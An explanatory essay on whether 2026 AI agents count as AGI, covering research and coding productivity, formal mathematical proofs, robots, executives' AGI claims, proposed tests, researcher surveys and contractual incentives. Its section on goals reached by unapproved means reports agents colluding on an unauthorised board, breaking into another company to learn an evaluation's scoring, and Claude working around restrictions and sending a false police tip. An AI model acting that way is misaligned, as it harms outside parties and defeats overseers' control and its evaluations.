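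Perhaps things changed at Google in those weeks, or perhaps Kavukcuoglu was counting help that does not show up in an index of model ability. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with measurements. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's 46 percent, because OpenAI counted tasks that researchers had chosen to hand over, while Google counted all code changes, including those a person wanted to steer.

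The evidence that AI helps with AI research is therefore fairly good, but much of that help goes to people who are still doing the job. In a small randomised trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The trial tested people and AI together on a single task, so it doesn't show how either model would have done alone.

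### More code, but few extra releases

Two 2026 studies of programmers show that a large increase in one part of a job can have a small effect on the final product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share the firm later had to undo did not rise.

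Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Sida Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At those rates, each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before.

The two results are compatible, because a company can accept twice as many code changes without having twice as many products that people want. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test the parts together and persuade customers to try the result. Developers told to double their output can also split one large change into two small ones, though the firm later undid only a small share of changes, which suggests that they were not simply submitting bad code.

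These findings partly support the argument from work. The small rise in releases suggests that much of a programmer's job involves following a product through until it is in use, which a system that only returns code on request could not do. But agents were already doing some of the coding, so the findings also show that being able to act on a computer is not enough to do the whole job.

### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

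Agents have achieved some very difficult goals in mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which dates from the 1980s. A team of AI agents found the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

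The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can have more than one factorisation. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 breaks down into primes in only one way, as 2 × 3. If we allow multiples of √−5, then 6 also equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. Mathematicians use an object called a class group to measure how badly unique factorisation fails. Class groups look irregular from one number system to the next, but Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind should appear. For one family of systems, for example, the number of elements in the group should be divisible by 3 about 44 percent of the time.

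A computer checked the main theorems, and this makes the goal much easier for agents to pursue. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Agents can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, losing only computing time. If one agent proves a preliminary result, the others can build on it without trusting that agent. Small mistakes can't accumulate, because the checker rejects them where they occur.

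In November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a theory of quantum gravity developed with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that physicists are still disputing it. In the same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had developed with Claude. The proof ran to about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read in a day, but the maintainers of Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirmed it the next day.

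A proof checker can't establish whether the theorem it has checked is the one people wanted. When Anthropic published a proof that two classes of algebraic problem differ, it acknowledged in the paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the claims in ordinary language. Mathematicians can usually settle this by reading a page or so of definitions, but in most paid work, finding out what the client meant is a much larger part of the job. The agents also had Pagano's guidance and did not do all of the mathematics alone, so the result is better evidence of what a directed team of agents can do than of full autonomy.

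### Robots

Many jobs involve physical work, and some of the early work on agents was about machines that moved. Zhu and Cai, who reviewed the evidence up to August 2026, conclude that robots and automated laboratories can do useful tasks under limited conditions, but have not been shown to work reliably without supervision in open surroundings. A controlled experiment can show that a robot can do a task with particular equipment, but it gives much less information about rare accidents, months of use or the effects of changing the equipment.

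A robot that folds a hundred dry shirts on a laboratory table may fail to fold a wet towel on a bed. Robots also learn more slowly than agents that work on software, because their motors wear out and nobody can restore a broken glass for another attempt.

Companies are making it simpler to connect agents to equipment. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a standard that would let an agent discover and operate many kinds of programmable device, whichever model the agent used. This may save engineers a lot of work, but an agent that can send commands to a robot arm still needs a way to judge how hard to grip an egg. People use AI heavily in science, but it helps less with laboratory experiments than with other research, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

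None of this is evidence that one robot can do the varied work of a household or a factory. How much that matters depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues considered only non-physical tasks, while OpenAI's Charter refers to most economically valuable work, and such work includes a lot of cooking, building and nursing.

### Does work require an agent?

The argument from work is strongest where a job has many steps whose results nobody can predict. The bathroom designer has to open a drawing, find that the toilet blocks the door, move it and look again. A chatbot could describe each step, but the client would then have to learn the drawing program. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose after agents got more time, more programs and a critic, which fits this account, though better models also contributed.

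Several specialized programs can sometimes do a job in place of one broad agent. A firm could divide the bathroom project between a program that draws plans and another that makes pictures, much as Drexler proposed. In practice, though, developers made considerable progress by giving a single general model many tools.

The definition is the weaker part. A person can have general intelligence without ever having used a drawing program, and an AI that could reason as well as that person might still be unable to produce a floor plan. Nilsson's employment test partly avoided this problem by measuring whether people could teach a system the job. The present evidence is incomplete by that standard because it mostly covers jobs that agents can start with full instructions and finish in one go.

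### Goals reached by means nobody approved

In July 2026, agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

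Agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

In October, Anthropic described a different set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

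These incidents are impressive examples of goal pursuit. Finding out how an evaluation is scored and recruiting other agents to help are the sort of unforeseen subgoals that Nilsson, in 1964, wanted machines to find. The agents also kept working towards them in surroundings that nobody had prepared, which Shakey could not do.

The agents were much worse at doing what people intended. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could attack the systems in the test, and a break-in at another company did not help with that. The setting may partly explain the behaviour, since agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to look for ways in and may have misjudged where the test ended. This explains Anthropic's cases less well, because an agent that works around a restriction has at least detected an obstacle.

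Neither report shows how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use. Even if it is rare, it matters for the argument from work, because staying within one's authority is part of almost any job. A clerk who can't get into a supplier's account will normally ask a manager for access, but an agent trained mainly to finish tasks may have learned that asking for help counts as failing.

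## Claims that general intelligence has arrived, and what researchers think, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in the magazine *Noema* that language models such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Auto-GPT and similar agents still lost track of simple jobs at the time. Although Norvig had co-written the textbook that taught students to think of AI as the design of agents, the argument in the essay, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", did not depend on a system acting by itself.

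Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their claim on the range of things language models could do. Earlier programs did a job that their designers had chosen in advance. Language models could discuss almost any topic, attempt many kinds of task, work in many languages and pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples. Some could also handle images. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations. They admitted that the models invented court cases and got sums wrong, but argued that a system can be general and still be bad at some things.

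Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he said in September 2026, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Predicting the next word well takes a lot of knowledge about the world, even though the task looks narrow. To continue "She left the ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had", a model needs to have learned what heat does. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system gains a much broader ability by mastering it. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose their speech to brain damage and still play chess or compose music.

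The essay seriously challenges the argument from definition, because it describes a kind of generality that passive systems plainly had. But it sets a low standard, and in the same year Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT only an "emerging" AGI. The two groups largely agreed about what the models could do, but disagreed about how well a system must perform to count as general.

### Brockman and Huang

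The claims of September 2026 focused much more on AI's ability to act. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

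Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Bauschard (2026) observes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that announcing an era is a historical claim, which is harder to prove wrong than a claim that a system has passed a test.

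In the interview Brockman suggested that Astra's "headline" ability was computer use. Until then, engineers had needed to write a separate connector for each program a model was to operate, and many programs offered no way to connect. A model that reads the screen and works the keyboard and mouse can use any program a person can. Brockman recalled that OpenAI had wanted this since November 2015, before the company properly started. It was also the idea behind its failed Universe project.

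Knowledge still mattered to the case made by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In the spring he had said that the debate over how far text models could go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. His position is close to the argument from missing parts. When the Stratechery interviewer asked whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously, Brockman said that whether memories are stored inside the model or in notes it writes for itself is a detail, as long as the whole system adapts to its user.

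Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", and congratulated OpenAI. He mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used for Astra and the 400,000 "coming online next", but did not define AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He also gave no reason for the claim based on what AI knows or does.

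Huang had given a reason in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could build a company worth a billion dollars. Lockwood quotes his reply, "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang imagined an agent creating a little app that a few billion people would use for 50 cents. The business might then fold, but he pointed out that Fridman "didn't say forever". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World. By August he was calling the AGI milestone senseless, as TechSpot reports in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

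One lucky app would be poor evidence of general intelligence, and most people never start a company. An AI that ran a much smaller business, a shop in San Francisco, fell behind with the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). A single shop can't settle what agents can do, but it tests Huang's idea better than an imaginary app does.

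### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs the annual AGI conference, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Some of the proposed tests are conversations or puzzles. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge has to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must create something that its designers can't explain from the system's design. For both, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed components of general intelligence.

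Other tests require much more action. In the coffee test, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the robot student test, it has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Astra has no body, so it could not take the first test, and it had been out for only a week, so nobody could have run the second. Nilsson's employment test, which measures the share of ordinary jobs a machine can do, would also take far longer than a product launch allows.

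The society did have OpenAI's own results. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, describes as closer to real office work. 吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers are checkable, but still often fails in long, vaguely specified processes. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between the scores is only a rough guide, but it fits what happened on freelance projects.

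AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Around the same time, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. Only the formalising and checking should count in judging whether Astra is an AGI.

### What the critics objected to

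Most of the critics were not complaining that Astra failed to act. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher involved in the early AGI movement, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet and use vast computing power for the simplest query. He said it should learn and reason better than people do while having read less than they have. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns. It will not persuade someone who cares only about what the finished system can do.

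Ben Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is weak evidence that Astra falls short of AGI, because AGI is meant to match people, not necessarily surpass them. A system that could do everything Goertzel can would easily qualify, but he didn't say that Astra could.

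Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied a stricter standard, that Astra match all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if it did, and would eat his hat if people didn't find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that it failed at. Even with such failures, Astra could still meet the more usual definition of general intelligence, which requires matching people at most things. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test, because "general" covers too much.

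The psychologist Gary Marcus was pleased that Astra had written explicit, symbolic world models for itself while playing unfamiliar games, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. His objection is the one most closely related to taking actions, and Astra's low score on the Remote Labor Index supports it.

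Huxiu argues more broadly that if AI had really crossed the threshold, the dispute would have ended. This doesn't follow, since people can agree about all of Astra's results and still define AGI differently. Some definitions are also loose enough to make it easy to claim that AGI has arrived. Forrester had forecast a first stage of AGI that would act in a specific domain under close supervision, and it concluded in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that this was now happening. But a system confined to one domain is not general in the sense that most people mean.

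### The ten-task bet

Marcus has at least committed himself to a test. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms appear in a post by Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI systems can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel of judges, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. In outline, the tasks are:

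1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and answer questions about the characters' motives.
2. Do much the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to someone who isn't an expert.
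7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries that change a field and deserve a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Almost no one could do tasks 7, 8 and 9, which require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. An AI that did all the other tasks would have only seven, so it would also have to do one of these three to win Brundage the bet. One reader objected under Marcus and Brundage's post that the three tasks verge on superintelligence. Passing the test would therefore be strong evidence of general ability, but failing it would not show that a system was less general than an ordinary adult.

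The test leaves unclear whether a general AI has to be an agent. A system could understand a film or write an obituary by answering a request. But it would have to act and see what happens to learn a game and, in practice, to write a large program without bugs. The three hardest tasks must be done with little or no human help, so they are partly tests of autonomy.

On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. Some now look much closer. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is relevant to the fourth, although those games were small, and the long computer-checked proofs of November are relevant to the tenth.

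### Ten abilities, and one system judged five ways

The definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares an AI with a well-educated adult, avoids prizes and professions. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of tests on people. Each ability is worth ten points:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-5's score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
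| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new kinds of problem, including planning | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind while using it | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Learning something new and keeping it | 0 |
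| Retrieving long-term memories | Recalling facts readily without inventing them | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and other sounds | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 |

The scores add up to 57. GPT-4 had 27, with nothing at all for reasoning, vision or hearing.

A total like this can hide a serious fault. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 percent, but if someone told it on Monday that a client had changed her address, it would send Thursday's letter to the old one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. The equal weights are also a choice, since few people think speed contributes as much to intelligence as reasoning does.

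Applying this definition and others to Astra gives very different verdicts:

| What AGI means | Does the system have to act on its own? | Is Astra an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| It can attempt almost any task put to it in language | No | Yes, and so were the chatbots of 2023 |
| It has the ten abilities of a well-educated adult | No | Probably not, because of its long-term memory |
| It learns new skills as efficiently as people do | Only where learning requires exploring | In small games, yes; more widely, unknown |
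| It outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Yes | No |
| It can do eight of the ten tasks in the bet | For some of the tasks | No, by Marcus's count in September |

The second verdict is a judgement based on Huxiu's report that Astra invented a useful notation while playing a game, but discarded it afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks.

Bauschard describes a harder test suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few people could pass this test either. A passive system might pass it, because Einstein got most of the way by thinking about results others had already measured. Silver and Sutton, however, had used a similar example to argue that an AI has to test its ideas against the world.

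### What researchers believe

Executives and well-known critics are a small and unusual sample. The best-known survey of other researchers appeared in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The panel of researchers who wrote the report invited others in the field to answer questions, and 475 people, mostly academics, responded. Seventy-six percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

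The question was about one method, though people often cite this figure as evidence that researchers think AGI is far away. Someone who thought that language models needed only a better memory, or practice at taking actions, could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI within five years. "Current approaches" also meant something different then, when the best agents could manage tasks of about an hour. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical of the field.

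For a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers whose work had appeared in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, replied. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

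They asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, again without help and more cheaply than people. The forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. The gap probably arises because the two words bring different things to mind. People asked about tasks may think of translating a page or writing a program, while people asked about occupations may think of everything a nurse handles in a week. Estimates that change this much with the wording are an unreliable basis for predicting a date.

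Neither survey asked whether general AI has to be an agent, or whether building agents is the best way to get there. The second comes closest by asking about "unaided" machines, but that wording makes autonomy part of the question, so the answers don't show whether researchers think general AI requires it. Grace and colleagues asked about some milestones that involve acting, such as building a payment website from scratch, and the combined forecasts gave several of these at least a 50 percent chance by 2028. The claim that many researchers see agents as the way to AGI therefore rests on what particular researchers have written and what companies have built. Both surveys came well before Astra and the mathematical proofs of 2026, and some respondents have presumably changed their minds since.

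### Missions, money and a contract

Several companies had promised to build AGI, so they needed each new product, including agents, to look like a step towards it, regardless of the evidence. OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and predicted in the same post that agents might join the workforce that year. Information Age reports that he has more recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

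Agents also gave customers a reason to pay for better models. Brockman told Stratechery that people who use a chatbot in place of a search engine may not notice when the model becomes more intelligent. A customer who asks for a museum's opening hours gets much the same answer from an excellent model as from an adequate one, but if she asks an agent to plan and book the whole visit, a better model is worth paying for. Such tasks also use far more computing, which benefits chip suppliers.

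Huang's company is the largest of these. The Next Web reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, and that Huang's post was a reply to the chief executive of Crusoe, who was calling the town where OpenAI trained Astra "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe had built the data centre there. Marcus has described the investment in AI as "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close, according to R&D World. None of this shows that the claims are false. The incentives also did not push everyone at OpenAI in the same direction. On the day of Huang's post, the lab's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and a slower pace.

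For some years, calling a system AGI also had legal consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main investor from 2019, gave Microsoft rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI used its Charter's definition of AGI, which required autonomy, so Microsoft would have had rights to a system that only answered questions, however much it knew.

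In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could earn its early investors about $100 billion in profit. This test would have been easier to apply legally, but it has little to do with intelligence. A new agreement in October 2025 moved the final decision on AGI from OpenAI's board to an independent panel of experts. It also let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models until 2032, even if the panel confirmed AGI.

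By September 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term, according to Huxiu. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Under the original clause, Brockman's welcoming reporters to the AGI era could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's best model. It now affected nobody's rights, which is a reason to give his words less weight than a formal declaration would have deserved.

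### Should AGI be the goal?

Some researchers think the field should stop aiming at AGI. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues argued this in 2025 in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. Two of them, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, had also argued against fully autonomous agents. The paper describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, and the events of September 2026 illustrate several of them.

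One trap is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Brockman, Huang and Forrester all said that AGI had arrived or was arriving, but Brockman had computer use in mind, Huang had earlier been thinking of a billion-dollar app, and Forrester meant supervised work in a single domain. Another trap is treating the goal as neutral when it contains a choice of values. In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made this objection to OpenAI's Charter, asking why economic value should decide what counts as general intelligence.

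Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn of a "goal lottery", in which a goal wins through funding or luck rather than merit. They use "generality debt" to describe developers relying on a system's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. For example, a company might release an assistant that can discuss anything without deciding whether it should advise people about their medicines. Patients would ask it anyway, and somebody would have to work out the rules after the first mistakes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues prefer many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and from the people affected. The AAAI respondents leaned the same way. Given a choice, 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, although 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until it could be made fully safe.

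The best reply is that aiming at generality has worked. For decades, researchers built separate programs for translation, summarising and answering questions. Language models then overtook most of them, although nobody had designed the models for any one of those jobs. Nilsson complained in 1995 that the field was giving up its original aim for success in specialities. A rule that every project must name a specific use might have ruled out GPT-3. Researchers can also make a vague goal more precise, as Hendrycks and colleagues tried to do by publishing a score that anyone can check.

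This reply justifies building broad systems, but it doesn't require a threshold for AGI. Researchers can ask how many kinds of work an agent can do, how often it fails and whether it stays within its instructions, without agreeing on when to call it AGI. Those answers are also more useful than the label to a company choosing an agent to handle its invoices.
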